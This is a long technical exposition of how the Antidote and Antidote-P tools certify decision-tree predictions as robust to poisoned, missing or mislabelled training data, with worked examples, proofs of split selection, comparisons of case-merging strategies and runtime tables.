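A budget of 2 out of 13 is large. In a bigger example with n = 10, a predicate divides 1,000 points into two sides of 500, one with 400 white points and 100 black, the other with 100 white and 400 black. The true score lies between 306.9 and 320, a range about 13 wide. Interval arithmetic gives [286.5, 333.2], about 47 wide. Of the 34 units of excess width, about 16 come from p and 1 − p, 5 from size and impurity, and 13 from the doubled budget. The doubled budget matters much more here than for x ≤ 10 because both sides have mixed labels and removals on either side can lower the score.

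This excess remains however large the dataset is. With two classes and at least n points of each class on each side, the interval for the score is always more than 4n wide, while the true range is always less than 2n wide. If a dataset becomes ten times larger with the same class proportions on each side, the scores and the gaps between the scores of different predicates also become ten times larger. With the budget unchanged, those gaps are more likely to exceed the width of the intervals.

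### Exact ranges

A tool could also bound a score without interval arithmetic. Since the score depends only on counts, the tool could list how many points of each class are missing from each side, calculate the score for each combination, and keep the smallest and largest results. For x ≤ 3, there are four groups of points, white and black on each side, and 15 ways to distribute at most two removals among them. One of these is impossible because it removes two black points from the left, which has only one. The other 14 combinations cover all 92 datasets.

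With k classes there are 2k groups, and the number of combinations is at most

C(n + 2k, 2k).

For n = 50 and two classes, this is 316,251, far fewer than the number of trees that retraining would take on a large dataset. But the tool has to repeat the count for every candidate predicate, and the number grows quickly with the number of classes, to about 32 million per predicate with three classes and about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ with ten.

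Gini impurity has a simple enough form to make nearly all of this counting unnecessary. Take a part with w white points and b black. Its contribution to the score, size times impurity, is

2wb / (w + b).

This never increases when w or b decreases, so removing points cannot raise the score. The largest possible score is therefore the score on T, which the ordinary learner already calculates. The true upper ends, 3.11 and 5.94, are the scores of x ≤ 10 and x ≤ 3 on all 13 points.

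The same is true with more than two classes. Size times impurity then equals the sum of squared errors when the class shares are used to forecast every point's label, and the class shares are the forecast that minimizes this sum. Leaving out a point removes its error, and recalculating the shares cannot increase the sum of the remaining errors.

For the lower end, suppose exactly r points are missing from a part. The denominator is then fixed at w + b − r, so the contribution is smallest when the product of the two remaining counts is smallest, which happens when all r points come from the rarer class. If that class has r points or fewer, the contribution falls to zero. With more than two classes, the points should come from the rarest class first, then the next rarest, and so on.

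The tool then only has to try each way of dividing the n removals between the two sides. For x ≤ 3 with n = 2, there are three possibilities.

| Removed from the left | Removed from the right | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.50 + 2.86 = 4.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 3.75 = 3.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 + 4.44 = 4.44 |

The minimum is 3.75, which is the true lower end. In general, finding it takes n + 1 calculations per predicate, or 51 for a budget of 50, however many classes there are. This assumes that each side has more than n points, since a predicate that leaves one side empty is no longer a candidate. For Gini impurity, then, computation time is not a reason to accept the wide intervals that both papers use. Other impurity measures would need a separate argument.

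Even exact ranges would not show how the predicates' scores vary together, because the same missing points affect all of them. In the 13-point example with n = 2, the true ranges for x ≤ 9 and x ≤ 10 are [1.6, 4.6] and [0, 3.11], which overlap, yet x ≤ 10 scores at least as well as x ≤ 9 on all 92 datasets. The score for x ≤ 9 is lowest when the black points at 0 and 4 are missing, and their removal also reduces the score for x ≤ 10 to zero.

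To use that connection, a tool would have to compare two predicates on the same dataset. Antidote instead calculates a separate interval for each predicate and chooses among predicates by comparing the intervals. For a similar problem in unlearning, Schelter and colleagues introduced a measure in 2021 that identifies splits that stay stable after a limited number of removals, according to *FUTURE* (2025).

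## Choosing splits when scores are known only as ranges

The score intervals of different predicates often overlap, so Antidote cannot always determine which predicate has the lowest score. Different datasets in the perturbed set may also have different best splits, so several predicates could be best even if every interval were exact. The abstract version of this step therefore returns a set of predicates. To be sound, the set must contain every predicate that the learner could choose on some dataset in γ(⟨T, n⟩). It may contain others, but each extra predicate makes the analysis follow a split the learner never makes.

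### The lowest upper bound

Write lb(φ) and ub(φ) for the lower and upper ends of the score interval of φ. Drews and colleagues first find the lowest upper bound among the predicates,

lub = min ub(φ),

and then keep every predicate whose lower bound does not exceed it:

{ φ : lb(φ) ≤ lub }.

Some predicate has lub as its upper bound, so its score is at most lub on every dataset. Any predicate whose lower bound is above lub always scores worse than that one, so the analysis can drop it.

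For example, suppose four predicates have the score intervals [2, 5], [3, 9], [5, 6] and [6, 8]. The lowest upper bound is 5. The first three predicates survive because their intervals start at 5 or below, and the fourth does not survive because its interval starts at 6. The second predicate survives even though its score could be as high as 9, because it could also be as low as 3.

Meyer and colleagues illustrate the corresponding rule for a maximum. Among the intervals [1, 2], [4, 8], [6, 7] and [4, 5], the greatest lower bound is 6, so they keep the intervals that contain 6, which are [4, 8] and [6, 7]. At the end of a run, Antidote-P uses this rule to find which labels could have the largest share of the data. If only one label remains, it certifies the input.

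### Why the true choice always survives

Let T′ be any dataset in γ(⟨T, n⟩), and let φ* be the predicate that the learner chooses on T′. Let ψ be a predicate whose upper bound is lub. Assume for the moment that every predicate divides every dataset into two non-empty parts. Then

lb(φ*) ≤ score(T′, φ*) ≤ score(T′, ψ) ≤ ub(ψ) = lub.

The outer two inequalities hold because the intervals are sound, so each predicate's score on T′ lies inside its interval. The middle one holds because the learner chose φ* when it could have chosen ψ. Hence lb(φ*) ≤ lub, and φ* remains a candidate.

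If several predicates tie for the lowest score on T′, the same argument applies to each, so the set covers every way of breaking the tie. To include these ties, the rule must use "≤" and not "<". In the 13-point example with n = 2, the exact range for x ≤ 12 starts at 28/9, or about 3.11, which is also the lowest upper bound. A strict inequality would drop x ≤ 12, but if the points at 11 and 12 are missing, x ≤ 12 and x ≤ 10 divide the remaining data in the same way, and the learner could choose either.

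The proof requires the intervals to be sound but not tight, so a tool could replace Antidote's interval arithmetic with exact ranges for Gini impurity without changing the selection rule or its proof.

### Predicates that split only some datasets

The learner considers only predicates that leave neither part empty. Whether a predicate meets this condition can depend on which points the attacker added. In the 13-point example, x ≤ 13 separates the point at 14 from the rest. If the attacker added that point, x ≤ 13 leaves one part of the clean data empty, so a learner trained on the clean data could not have chosen it.

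Drews and colleagues define two sets of predicates to deal with this:

- The universal set Φ∀ contains the predicates that split every dataset in γ(⟨T, n⟩). Both of their sides must have more than n points in T, so that no choice of n removals can empty either.
- The existential set Φ∃ contains the predicates that split at least one dataset in γ(⟨T, n⟩). It is enough to check T itself, because a predicate that splits a subset of T also splits T.

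With n = 2, all twelve predicates in the example are existential. Eight of them, from x ≤ 2 to x ≤ 11, are also universal. The other four, x ≤ 0, x ≤ 1, x ≤ 12 and x ≤ 13, each have one side with only one or two points.

The full rule takes the threshold from the universal set and applies it to the existential set. If Φ∀ is not empty, the analysis returns

{ φ ∈ Φ∃ : lb(φ) ≤ lub(Φ∀) },

where lub(Φ∀) is the lowest upper bound among the universal predicates. The survivors must come from Φ∃, because a predicate that splits only some of the datasets may be the best split on one of them. The threshold comes from Φ∀ because the proof compares φ* with ψ on the same dataset T′, so ψ has to be available there. An upper bound for x ≤ 13 does not in general limit the best score on datasets that lack the point at 14, since the learner cannot use x ≤ 13 on them. A universal ψ is available on every T′,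 and the proof goes through.

Gini impurity is an exception, and a tool that uses it could take the threshold from the existential set too. Suppose ψ leaves T′ whole. The empty side contributes nothing to the score formula, so the formula gives |T′| · Gini(T′), which still lies within the interval for ψ. Splitting a dataset never increases its size-weighted Gini impurity, so the predicate φ* that the learner chooses on T′ scores no higher than |T′| · Gini(T′), and lb(φ*) ≤ ub(ψ) as before. The existential set contains the universal set, so its lowest upper bound is the same or lower, and the rule would keep the same predicates or fewer. Drews and colleagues do not make this refinement, but their rule also works for scores that a split can make worse.

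If Φ∀ is empty, there is no threshold, so the analysis returns every predicate in Φ∃ together with ⋄, the null value for "no split". It includes ⋄ because there may be a dataset that no predicate can divide, on which the learner stops and takes the majority label of all its points. For example, a training set might have seven records, five with identical features (three labelled white and two black) and two with different features. With n = 2, the attacker might have added those last two. Without them, no test can separate the other five, so the learner stops even though their labels are mixed.

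When Φ∀ is not empty, the analysis can leave out ⋄, because a universal predicate splits every dataset. But Φ∀ can also be empty when every dataset can be split. With n = 6 in the 13-point example, no threshold has more than six points on both sides, so Φ∀ is empty and the rule adds ⋄. This "no split" outcome is spurious, because at least seven points always remain, all at different positions, and some threshold always separates them.

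A universal predicate needs at least n + 1 points on each side, so Φ∀ is always empty once the current dataset has fewer than 2n + 2 points. Selection then keeps every predicate that splits the current data, however bad its score. If a training set of 800 points splits evenly each time and the budget n is eight, this happens after six splits, when 12 or 13 points remain.

In the *Communications of the ACM* version of the paper, Drews and colleagues give only the simple rule with a single set of predicates, and note that they omit some corner cases for clarity. The simple rule never returns ⋄, so anyone implementing the analysis needs the conference version.

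### A robust label that the published rules cannot prove

In the 13-point example with n = 2, x ≤ 10 is a best split on every dataset. If it were the only predicate kept, the analysis would certify the white label of the input 5. Neither Drews and colleagues nor Meyer and colleagues carry out the selection step for this example, so the table below gives an independent calculation from the published formulas, using the optimal rule for class proportions. It also gives the exact score ranges, counting only datasets that the predicate splits. The last column shows whether the white points on the same side of the split as 5 outnumber the black ones by more than two, which is the condition for a safe white label.

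| Predicate | Score interval, published rules | Exact score range | Points on the side of 5 | White is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | [3.00, 10.40] | [4.20, 5.83] | 7 white, 5 black | no |
| x ≤ 1 | [2.67, 12.15] | [4.80, 6.45] | 6 white, 5 black | no |
| x ≤ 2 | [2.25, 13.81] | [4.44, 6.33] | 5 white, 5 black | no |
| x ≤ 3 | [1.71, 11.35] | [3.75, 5.94] | 4 white, 5 black | no |
| x ≤ 4 | [1.33, 13.78] | [4.00, 6.40] | 4 white, 4 black | no |
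| x ≤ 7 | [0.80, 12.72] | [3.43, 6.10] | 4 white, 2 black | no |
| x ≤ 8 | [0, 11.60] | [2.67, 5.52] | 5 white, 2 black | yes |
| x ≤ 9 | [0, 8.67] | [1.60, 4.60] | 6 white, 2 black | yes |
| x ≤ 10 | [0, 5.14] | [0, 3.11] | 7 white, 2 black | yes |
| x ≤ 11 | [1.25, 6.56] | [1.75, 4.20] | 7 white, 3 black | yes |
| x ≤ 12 | [2.22, 11.60] | [3.11, 5.09] | 7 white, 4 black | yes |
| x ≤ 13 | [3.00, 10.40] | [4.20, 5.83] | 7 white, 5 black | no |

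Under the published rules, the predicate x ≤ 10 has the lowest upper bound, 5.14. No predicate has a lower bound above 3, so the selection step eliminates none of the twelve.

One bad split among the remaining candidates is enough to prevent a proof. The input 5 fails the test x ≤ 3, so the analysis keeps the nine points above 3, four white and five black. If up to two of these points are removed, the share of white lies in [2/7, 4/7] and the share of black in [3/7, 5/7]. These intervals overlap, so neither label is certain, and the analysis returns "don't know".

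The published rules cannot certify any input in this example with n = 2. Every input falls on one side of x ≤ 3 or the other, and the left side, with three white points and one black, is no safer because removing two white points leaves a tie. Even with a budget of one, the rules cannot certify the input 5. The lowest upper bound becomes 3.94 and the lower bound for x ≤ 3 becomes 3, so x ≤ 3 still survives, and black points still outnumber white ones on its right side.

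Exact score ranges are enough to prove the label robust. The upper end of each range is the score on the full dataset, so the threshold is the score of the ordinary learner's choice, 28/9. A predicate is kept only if two removals could bring its score down to that threshold. Five predicates are kept, x ≤ 8 to x ≤ 12. The input 5 goes left on all five, and white is safe on each left side. By the soundness argument above, no other predicate can be a best split on any of the 92 datasets, so the label is robust. This proof checks the five branches separately, without joining them.

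These five are also exactly the predicates that the learner could choose with integer thresholds and arbitrary tie-breaking, because each of the other four can make the same split as x ≤ 10 when some points are missing. For x ≤ 9, the missing point is 10. For x ≤ 8, the points at 9 and 10 are missing. For x ≤ 11, the missing point is 11, and for x ≤ 12, the points at 11 and 12 are missing.

The tool must combine the corrections for impurity and size with a single budget shared between the two sides. The corrections alone leave the lower end for x ≤ 3 at 2.86, below the threshold of 3.11. Sharing the budget alone would leave the upper end for x ≤ 10 at 5.14.

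Even exact ranges are not always sufficient. With a budget of three, the score of x ≤ 3 can fall to 2.86 when the black point at 0 and two white points above 3 are removed. That is below 3.11, so x ≤ 3 remains a possible split and prevents a proof for the input 5. But removing the same points also lowers the score of x ≤ 10 to 1.67. Checking every combination of up to three removals shows that x ≤ 10 always has the lower score, but this cannot be determined from separate ranges for the two predicates.

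The example is unusually hard because the budget of two points is 15% of the data. If each of the 13 points is replaced by ten identical ones and the budget stays at two, the published rules give x ≤ 10 an upper bound of 32.5. The lowest lower bounds among the other splits are 38.9 for x ≤ 11 and 39.4 for x ≤ 9, so x ≤ 10 is the only split kept. Its left side has 70 white points and 20 black, and Antidote's rules certify the input 5 immediately. Datasets are smaller further down a tree, so the wide intervals are more likely to prevent a proof there.

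### Thresholds between real values

So far, the predicates have come from a fixed list. But learners that place thresholds for real-valued features midway between neighbouring values create new predicates when points are missing. In the 13-point example, removing the point at 11 moves the threshold from 10.5 to 11.

With up to two points missing, 25 different thresholds are possible in this example, compared with twelve on the full dataset. In general, the next remaining value above a given one could be any of the n + 1 values that follow it in T, so there can be about n + 1 times as many possible thresholds as distinct values.

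Drews and colleagues avoid listing the tests individually by using symbolic predicates. For each pair of neighbouring values a and b in T, the predicate x ≤ [a, b) stands for every test x ≤ τ with a ≤ τ < b. The example needs only twelve predicates, one for each gap between points.

All the tests in one symbolic predicate divide the training data in the same way, since no point of T lies strictly between a and b. The analysis can therefore count the points on each side and calculate a score interval as before. But the input x may lie in the gap, so the test has three possible outcomes:

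- It is true if the value of x is at most a, because x then passes for every τ.
- It is false if the value of x is at least b, because x then fails for every τ.
- It is "maybe" if the value of x lies strictly between a and b.

When a test returns "maybe" for an input, the analysis has to follow both sides of the split. For example, the input 5, which lies between the training points at 4 and 7, fails x ≤ 4 but passes x ≤ 6, even though both tests split the training data identically. If x ≤ [4, 7) remains a candidate, the analysis has to consider both the left side, with three white points and two black, and the right side, with four white and four black.

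The same issue arises with integer thresholds. In an example from Meyer and colleagues about hiring by test score, no training record has a score of 4, so "score ≤ 3" and "score ≤ 4" produce the same partition, and their implementation treats them as a single predicate. The two tests are equally good splits of the training data, but they send an applicant with a score of 4 down different branches. A proof that allows for either test therefore has to cover both branches for that applicant.

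The interval [a, b) includes a because a threshold can equal the value of a missing point. When the point at 11 is missing, the new threshold is 11, which belongs to [11, 12). An input of 11 passes this test but fails every test with a threshold in [10, 11). The interval excludes b because the test x ≤ b would put the training points at b on the left, which is a different split of T and so belongs to the next symbolic predicate.

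Symbolic predicates could in principle break the selection rule. On a given dataset T′, some of them contain no threshold that the learner would consider. If such a predicate scored lower than every real candidate, it could lower the cutoff for keeping predicates and exclude the one the learner would choose.

Every symbolic predicate x ≤ [a, b) that splits T′ has the same score on T′ as some real candidate. Let a′ be the largest value of x in T′ that is at most a, and let b′ be the smallest that is at least b. Then a′ and b′ are neighbours in T′, and the learner considers the midpoint between them. That midpoint may lie outside [a, b), but splitting there puts the same points of T′ on each side as x ≤ [a, b) does, so the two scores are equal. The lowest score among the symbolic predicates on T′ is therefore the lowest score among the real candidates.

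In the other direction, every midpoint the learner might choose lies in exactly one gap [a, b) of the full dataset, and the symbolic predicate for that gap has the same score on T′ as the midpoint. The inequalities in the soundness proof then apply to the symbolic predicate, so the abstract learner keeps this predicate, which covers the threshold the learner chose.

The method loses some precision because a symbolic predicate does not record where in the gap the threshold lies. Take the input 12 with n = 2, and suppose the tool uses exact score ranges. The tool keeps the predicate x ≤ [12, 13) because it ties for the best score when the points at 11 and 12 are missing, where it divides the remaining data the same way as x ≤ [10, 11). The input 12 satisfies x ≤ [12, 13) and goes left, where white is the majority, but it fails x ≤ [10, 11) and goes right, where all points are black, so the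 analysis cannot prove a label. But a learner that uses midpoints would place the threshold between 10 and 13 at 11.5 when 11 and 12 are missing, and this is the highest threshold it can choose on any of the 92 datasets. The input 12 therefore always goes right and is classified as black.

Real-valued features also mean more predicates to score. In the handwritten-digit images that Drews and colleagues use, each pixel has one of 256 brightness levels, so a single pixel can produce up to 255 symbolic predicates. Their black-and-white version needs only one predicate per pixel, and the analysis runs faster on it.

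## Merging cases or keeping them apart

If selection leaves only one predicate, the analysis restricts the abstract training set to x's side of that split and moves on to the next level. If it leaves several, x's side differs between predicates, so the analysis has to account for x's side of each split. Antidote's Box version joins these sides into one abstract training set after every split, while its Disjuncts version keeps a separate abstract training set for each.

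### Filtering over several predicates

Box finds which side of each surviving predicate x falls on. If a symbolic predicate's outcome for x is "maybe", Box includes both sides. This happens at most once per feature, because x lies in at most one gap between that feature's neighbouring values.

Box then joins everything it has collected. For abstract training sets ⟨T₁, n₁⟩, ⟨T₂, n₂⟩ and so on, repeated joins give the union U of their datasets, with the budget

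max over all i of (nᵢ + |U \ Tᵢ|).

A single side that lacks many points of U is enough to raise the budget of the whole description.

An example from Drews and colleagues shows how much damage this can do. It starts with the nine points to the left of x ≤ 10, a budget of 1 and the input 4. Suppose that x ≤ 3 and x ≤ 4 survive the next selection (Drews and colleagues chose them for illustration, without checking that they would). The input fails x ≤ 3, so its side of that split is the points at 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. It passes x ≤ 4, so its side of that one is the points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The two sides have only the point at 4 in common. Their union is all nine points, each side lacks four of these, and the budget becomes 4 + 1 = 5:

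⟨{4, 7, 8, 9, 10}, 1⟩ ⊔ ⟨{0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, 1⟩ = ⟨{0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9, 10}, 5⟩.

After the join, Box has the same nine points as before the split, but its budget is five times as large. The two sides represented six datasets each, 12 in all, and their join represents 382.

Another split loses more precision. With a budget of 5, a predicate is universal only if each side has at least six points. That is impossible with nine points, so all eight predicates remain. The smallest sides that contain the input 4 have five points, all of which may be missing. Joining the sides then gives a budget of 4 + 5 = 9, which allows every subset of the nine points, including the empty one, so no label can be proved from there.

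When x passes every surviving predicate, the group of predicates it fails is empty. Drews and colleagues write the result for an empty group as ⟨∅, 0⟩ and treat it as having no effect in a join. But ⟨∅, 0⟩ stands for one dataset, the empty one, so applying the join formula literally to ⟨T, n⟩ and ⟨∅, 0⟩ gives a budget of |T| rather than n. An implementation therefore needs a special value for "no datasets at all".

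### Runs that stop early

Joins also arise because the learner stops when all its points have the same label. An abstract training set often covers some datasets with a single label and others with several, so the analysis has to follow both the path where the learner stops and the path where it keeps splitting.

For the path that stops, let Tᵢ be the points of T with label i. A dataset in which every label is i must lack all the other points, so none exists if there are more than n of these. Otherwise the datasets with only label i are exactly those of

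⟨Tᵢ, n − |T \ Tᵢ|⟩,

because removing the other points uses up part of the budget. For the nine points to the left of x ≤ 10, with n = 2, the only such dataset consists of the seven white points. A dataset with only black points would require seven removals.

Restricting the analysis to single-class datasets here makes it more precise. Suppose T has three white points and two black, and n is 2. The learner stops early only if both black points are missing, and the label is then white. If the analysis used the unrestricted ⟨T, 2⟩ on this path, it would also include datasets with a black majority, on which the learner would not have stopped.

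Drews and colleagues keep ⟨T, n⟩ unchanged on the path that continues, because an abstract training set cannot express the condition that at least two labels remain. This is sound, but it includes the single-label datasets that the other path already covers.

The learner also stops when no predicate can divide its data. If selection returns ⋄, the value for "no split", the analysis sends the current description to the end unfiltered, and Box has to join it with the results of the remaining splits. With 17 points and a budget of eight, for example, the universal set is always empty, so ⋄ is always among the results. If x's side of a surviving split has ten points, joining it with the unfiltered 17 adds the seven missing points to the budget, which becomes 8 + 7 = 15.

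A tool could avoid the join for single-label datasets. If all the points in a dataset have the same label, a learner that kept splitting would give x the same label as one that stopped, because every part of the dataset has that label too. The path that continues therefore already covers these datasets. When T has mixed labels, a tool could drop the path that stops, and its "robust" verdicts would still be correct. When T has only one label, the tool should keep the path that stops and drop the other, because further splits would shrink the dataset until the budget covered all of it.

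### A separate description for every case

Disjuncts stores a set of cases. Each case consists of an abstract training set and a set of possible predicates, and the join of two sets of cases is their union. The analysis applies every operation to each case separately. If five predicates remain after selection in one case, that case splits into five. Each new case has its own dataset and keeps the original budget, which is reduced only if it exceeds the number of points in the new dataset.

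The 13-point example with n = 2 and the input 5 shows the benefit of keeping cases apart. With exact score ranges, Disjuncts checks the left sides of x ≤ 8 to x ≤ 12 separately and certifies the input. Box joins these five sides. The largest has 11 points, seven white and four black, and the smallest lacks four of these, so the budget rises from 2 to 6. Removing six white points would leave one white and four black, so Box returns "don't know". With n = 1, only the splits x ≤ 9, x ≤ 10 and x ≤ 11 remain possible. Joining their left sides gives seven white points, three black points and a budget of 3, so Box certifies the input too.

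Given enough time and memory, Disjuncts proves everything that Box proves. A wider description never leads to a narrower result at any step of the analysis, so Box's final description covers all the final cases in Disjuncts.

But if s predicates survive each selection, there are sᵈ cases after d splits, so ten survivors each time would mean 10,000 cases at depth 4. For the input 5 in the 13-point example, the published rules keep all twelve predicates at the first split when n = 2, and the next split could produce up to 101 cases, leaving aside runs that stop early. Many of these are duplicates, because splitting on x ≤ 10 and then x ≤ 3 leaves the same points as splitting in the opposite order. A tool that recognised duplicates would have at most 45 cases to process.

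Keeping the cases apart does not narrow the score intervals. Under the published rules, the spurious split x ≤ 3 survives in the 13-point example and becomes a separate case, so the proof for input 5 fails, as it does in Box.

The analysis also loses precision when a case no longer records why the learner chose its predicate. In the nine-point example with the input 4, the left side of x ≤ 4 has three white points and two black. A budget of 1 allows a tie there, so Disjuncts cannot prove the label. The tie requires one of the white points at 1, 2 and 3 to be missing, but then x ≤ 0 scores 1.71 and x ≤ 4 scores 2, so the learner would choose x ≤ 0. It chooses x ≤ 4 only when the black point at 0 is missing, which leaves three white points and one black on the left. The label of 4 is white on all ten datasets, but the description ⟨{0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, 1⟩ includes combinations of points that never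 occur with this split.

### The soundness theorem and the final test

At the end of a run, Box has one abstract training set ⟨T′, n′⟩ and computes an interval for the proportion of each class. The theorem that Drews and colleagues prove for the whole analysis is that x is robust to n poisoned points if the lower bound for some class exceeds the upper bound for every other class:

lᵢ > uⱼ for every j ≠ i.

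The inequality is strict to rule out ties. The proof follows the ordinary learner as it runs on an arbitrary dataset in Δₙ(T). At the start, ⟨T, n⟩ covers this dataset by definition. Abstract selection keeps whichever predicate the learner picks, and the description restricted to x's side of that predicate covers the points the learner keeps. The join may add datasets but never loses any, and if the learner stops early, one of the stopping paths covers its current data. The learner's final dataset therefore lies in γ(⟨T′, n′⟩). If class i passes the test, it has the largest share in every dataset in γ(⟨T′, n′⟩), so the learner returns i. Every dataset in Δₙ(T) therefore gives x the same label.

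In Disjuncts, the learner's final dataset lies in at least one of the cases, but we don't know which. The same class must therefore pass the test in every case. The input 12 in the 13-point example does not meet this requirement even with exact score ranges, because its label is certainly black after x ≤ 10 and certainly white after x ≤ 12.

Meyer and colleagues apply the same condition by pooling the possible labels from all the surviving predicates and checking that only one remains.

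### Time and memory

Drews and colleagues compared the two versions on MNIST-1-7-Binary, their set of handwritten ones and sevens in black and white. The table shows the results for 100 test images at depth 3, with a budget of 64.

| Version | Inputs proved robust | Time per input | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 15 | 0.7 s | 150 MB |
| Disjuncts | 52 | 32 s | 1,650 MB |

Disjuncts proved robustness for more than three times as many inputs as Box, but it used about 46 times the running time and 11 times the memory. Both versions calculate scores in the same way, so most of the proofs that Box missed here failed because of its joins.

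The running time of Disjuncts rises steeply with depth, from 0.3 seconds at depth 1 to 0.5 at depth 2, 32 at depth 3 and 933 at depth 4. The small increase from depth 1 to depth 2 suggests that few predicates remain after the selection at the root, where 64 points are only 0.5% of the data. Further down, more predicates remain, and each new case needs its own selection.

At depth 4 with a budget of 128, Box still proved one input, while Disjuncts ran out of time under the limit of one hour per input. For their main results, Drews and colleagues count an input as proved if either version succeeds, which corresponds to running both at once.

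Antidote-P uses Disjuncts throughout, and Meyer and colleagues report that its time and memory grow exponentially with the amount of tampering. They measured this for flipped labels in Adult Income, an income-prediction dataset of 32,561 people, using trees of depth 2.

| Share of labels the attacker may have flipped | Time per input | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6 s | 0.01 GB |
| 0.2% | 74 s | 0.8 GB |
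| 0.4% | 810 s | 9.7 GB |
| 0.6% | 5,200 s | 60 GB |

Some of their other runs failed because they needed more than 96 GB of memory. By contrast, inputs from two smaller datasets, COMPAS (criminal records used to predict reoffending) and Drug Consumption, typically took less than a tenth of a second each. Meyer and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of distinct feature values, since each value adds a predicate to check. Adult Income has 22,100 distinct values, Drug Consumption has 219 and COMPAS has 53. Tree depth probably contributed too, since their main experiments used depth 2 for Adult Income and depth 1 for the other two.

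Even without joins, deeper trees are much harder to certify. When the attacker may have flipped 0.1% of the labels in Drug Consumption, about one record in 1,262, Antidote-P certified 94.5% of test inputs at depth 1, 83.8% at depth 2 and 8.5% at depth 3. Some of the uncertified predictions may really change when one label does. Retraining on every possible dataset would be quick with so few flips, and would show how many of the failures are due to the analysis.

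*Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) studies learners that add random noise to protect privacy. It describes earlier results for ordinary tree learners similarly, reporting that at depth 4, four poisoned samples are often enough to reduce the guarantees to zero. An exception is the proof for MNIST-1-7-Binary with 128 poisoned points at the same depth, but it covers only one of 100 inputs.

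### Merging only some of the cases

Drews and colleagues propose a compromise in which the tool joins some cases and keeps others apart. Meyer and colleagues did not try this in Antidote-P. The analysis would be sound under any rule for choosing which cases to join, because a join covers everything its inputs covered. The rule would affect only precision and the amount of computation.

The simplest version would skip the join after the last split. Since no further selection follows, the tool would only have to run the final test once for each surviving predicate. At depth 1, this gives the same verdicts as Disjuncts. In deeper trees, it would still join the cases at every earlier level.

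A tool could reduce the number of cases between levels by joining those that share most of their points. If two cases have the same budget, joining them raises it by the larger of |T₁ \ T₂| and |T₂ \ T₁|. Neighbouring thresholds on one feature usually leave nearly the same points on x's side, so the increase is small. In the nine-point example, x ≤ 3 and x ≤ 4 are also neighbours, but the input 4 lies on opposite sides of them, which is why their join is so imprecise.

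Five splits survive for the input 5, with n = 2 and exact score ranges. The next table shows the result of joining different groups of their left sides. White is safe if it leads by more than the budget.

| Left sides joined | White and black points | Budget | White is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 8 to x ≤ 12 | 7 and 4 | 6 | no |
| x ≤ 8, x ≤ 9 and x ≤ 10 | 7 and 2 | 4 | yes |
| x ≤ 11 and x ≤ 12 | 7 and 4 | 3 | no |
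| x ≤ 11 alone | 7 and 3 | 2 | yes |
| x ≤ 12 alone | 7 and 4 | 2 | yes |

Three descriptions are enough for a proof: one for the first three splits, one for x ≤ 11 and one for x ≤ 12. Two are not enough, because x ≤ 12 has to stay separate and the proof fails if the other four splits are all joined.

A practical tool could set a maximum number of cases and, whenever it exceeded that number, join the two that would raise the budget least when joined. A maximum of one would give Box, and no maximum would give Disjuncts. With a maximum, the number of cases would grow no faster than the maximum multiplied by the depth of the tree. However, cases that share most of their points are not always safe to join. The left sides of x ≤ 11 and x ≤ 12 differ by a single point, but joining them is enough to make the proof fail.

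## Inserted points, flipped labels and errors confined to a group

Antidote deals with records that someone may have added to the data. Training data can also be wrong because a survey skipped low-income neighbourhoods, managers rated women unfairly, or an attacker deleted records. Meyer and colleagues built Antidote-P to handle a wider range of errors. The user describes the suspected errors in a small language, and the tool runs the tree learner on a description of every dataset that might have existed without them. Antidote-P reuses most of Antidote's analysis but needs new rules for class proportions, filtering and dataset sizes.

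### Three basic errors

The language has three basic components. Each describes possible repairs to T, the dataset that the defender holds:

- MISSₘ(T) = { T′ ⊇ T : |T′ \ T| ≤ m }. Up to m records are absent from T, and T′ restores them.
- FLIPₗ(T) contains every dataset with the same records and feature values as T but at most l different labels.
- FAKEₖ(T) = { T′ ⊆ T : |T \ T′| ≤ k }. Up to k records do not belong in T, and T′ leaves them out. This is Antidote's perturbed set Δₖ(T).

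A repair reverses the error, so MISS inserts points to account for deleted ones. If T is clean today, a proof for MISSₘ also shows that nobody can change the prediction by adding up to m points later, which a proof for FAKE cannot show.

None of the three components changes feature values. But replacing a record amounts to removing it and inserting another, so a user who suspects that up to n records are wrong in some unknown way can combine MISSₙ with FAKEₙ.

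With two classes and the same budget, FLIP and FAKE contain the same number of datasets, one for each choice of points to flip or remove. MISS can contain infinitely many, because a missing record could have any feature values. In that case, it is impossible to retrain on every dataset.

The analysis can still handle MISS because the learner works with counts. Meyer and colleagues use an example of nine job applicants with test scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The employer accepted those who scored 5, 6, 7 and 9 and rejected the other five. The best single split is "score ≤ 3", which puts four rejected applicants on the left, and four accepted and one rejected on the right. If the learner can place thresholds only at 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the thresholds divide the possible scores into nine ranges. An inserted applicant falls into one of these ranges with one of two labels, so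 the infinitely many datasets in MISS₁ produce only 19 different sets of counts, including the original.

### Which change moves a share most

The analysis bounds the share of points with label i by considering the changes that lower and raise it the most. Let T contain N points, c of which have label i.

For MISS, inserting a points with label i and b points with other labels changes the share to

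(c + a) / (N + a + b).

This rises with a and falls with b. The share is therefore lowest when all m inserted points have other labels, and highest when they all have label i:

[c / (N + m), (c + m) / (N + m)].

For FLIP, the number of points stays the same and each flip changes c by at most one. The only complication is that there may be fewer than l points to flip in the required direction:

[(c − min(l, c)) / N, (c + min(l, N − c)) / N].

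For FAKE, the lowest share comes from removing points with label i and the highest from removing other points, as in Antidote's optimal rule.

The table applies these rules, with a budget of one, to the nine applicants. The last two columns give the shares on each side of "score ≤ 3".

| Error | Accepted, all nine | Accepted, score above 3 | Rejected, score up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISS₁ | [4/10, 5/10] | [4/6, 5/6] | [4/5, 1] |
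| FLIP₁ | [3/9, 5/9] | [3/5, 1] | [3/4, 1] |
| FAKE₁ | [3/8, 4/8] | [3/4, 1] | [1, 1] |

Meyer and colleagues give the share of accepted applicants among all nine as [4/10, 6/10] under MISS₁ and [4/9, 6/9] under FLIP₁. Neither interval matches their formulas. The FLIP₁ interval would be correct for the rejected applicants, who number five. The MISS₁ interval is wrong for both classes, since the share of rejected applicants lies in [5/10, 6/10].

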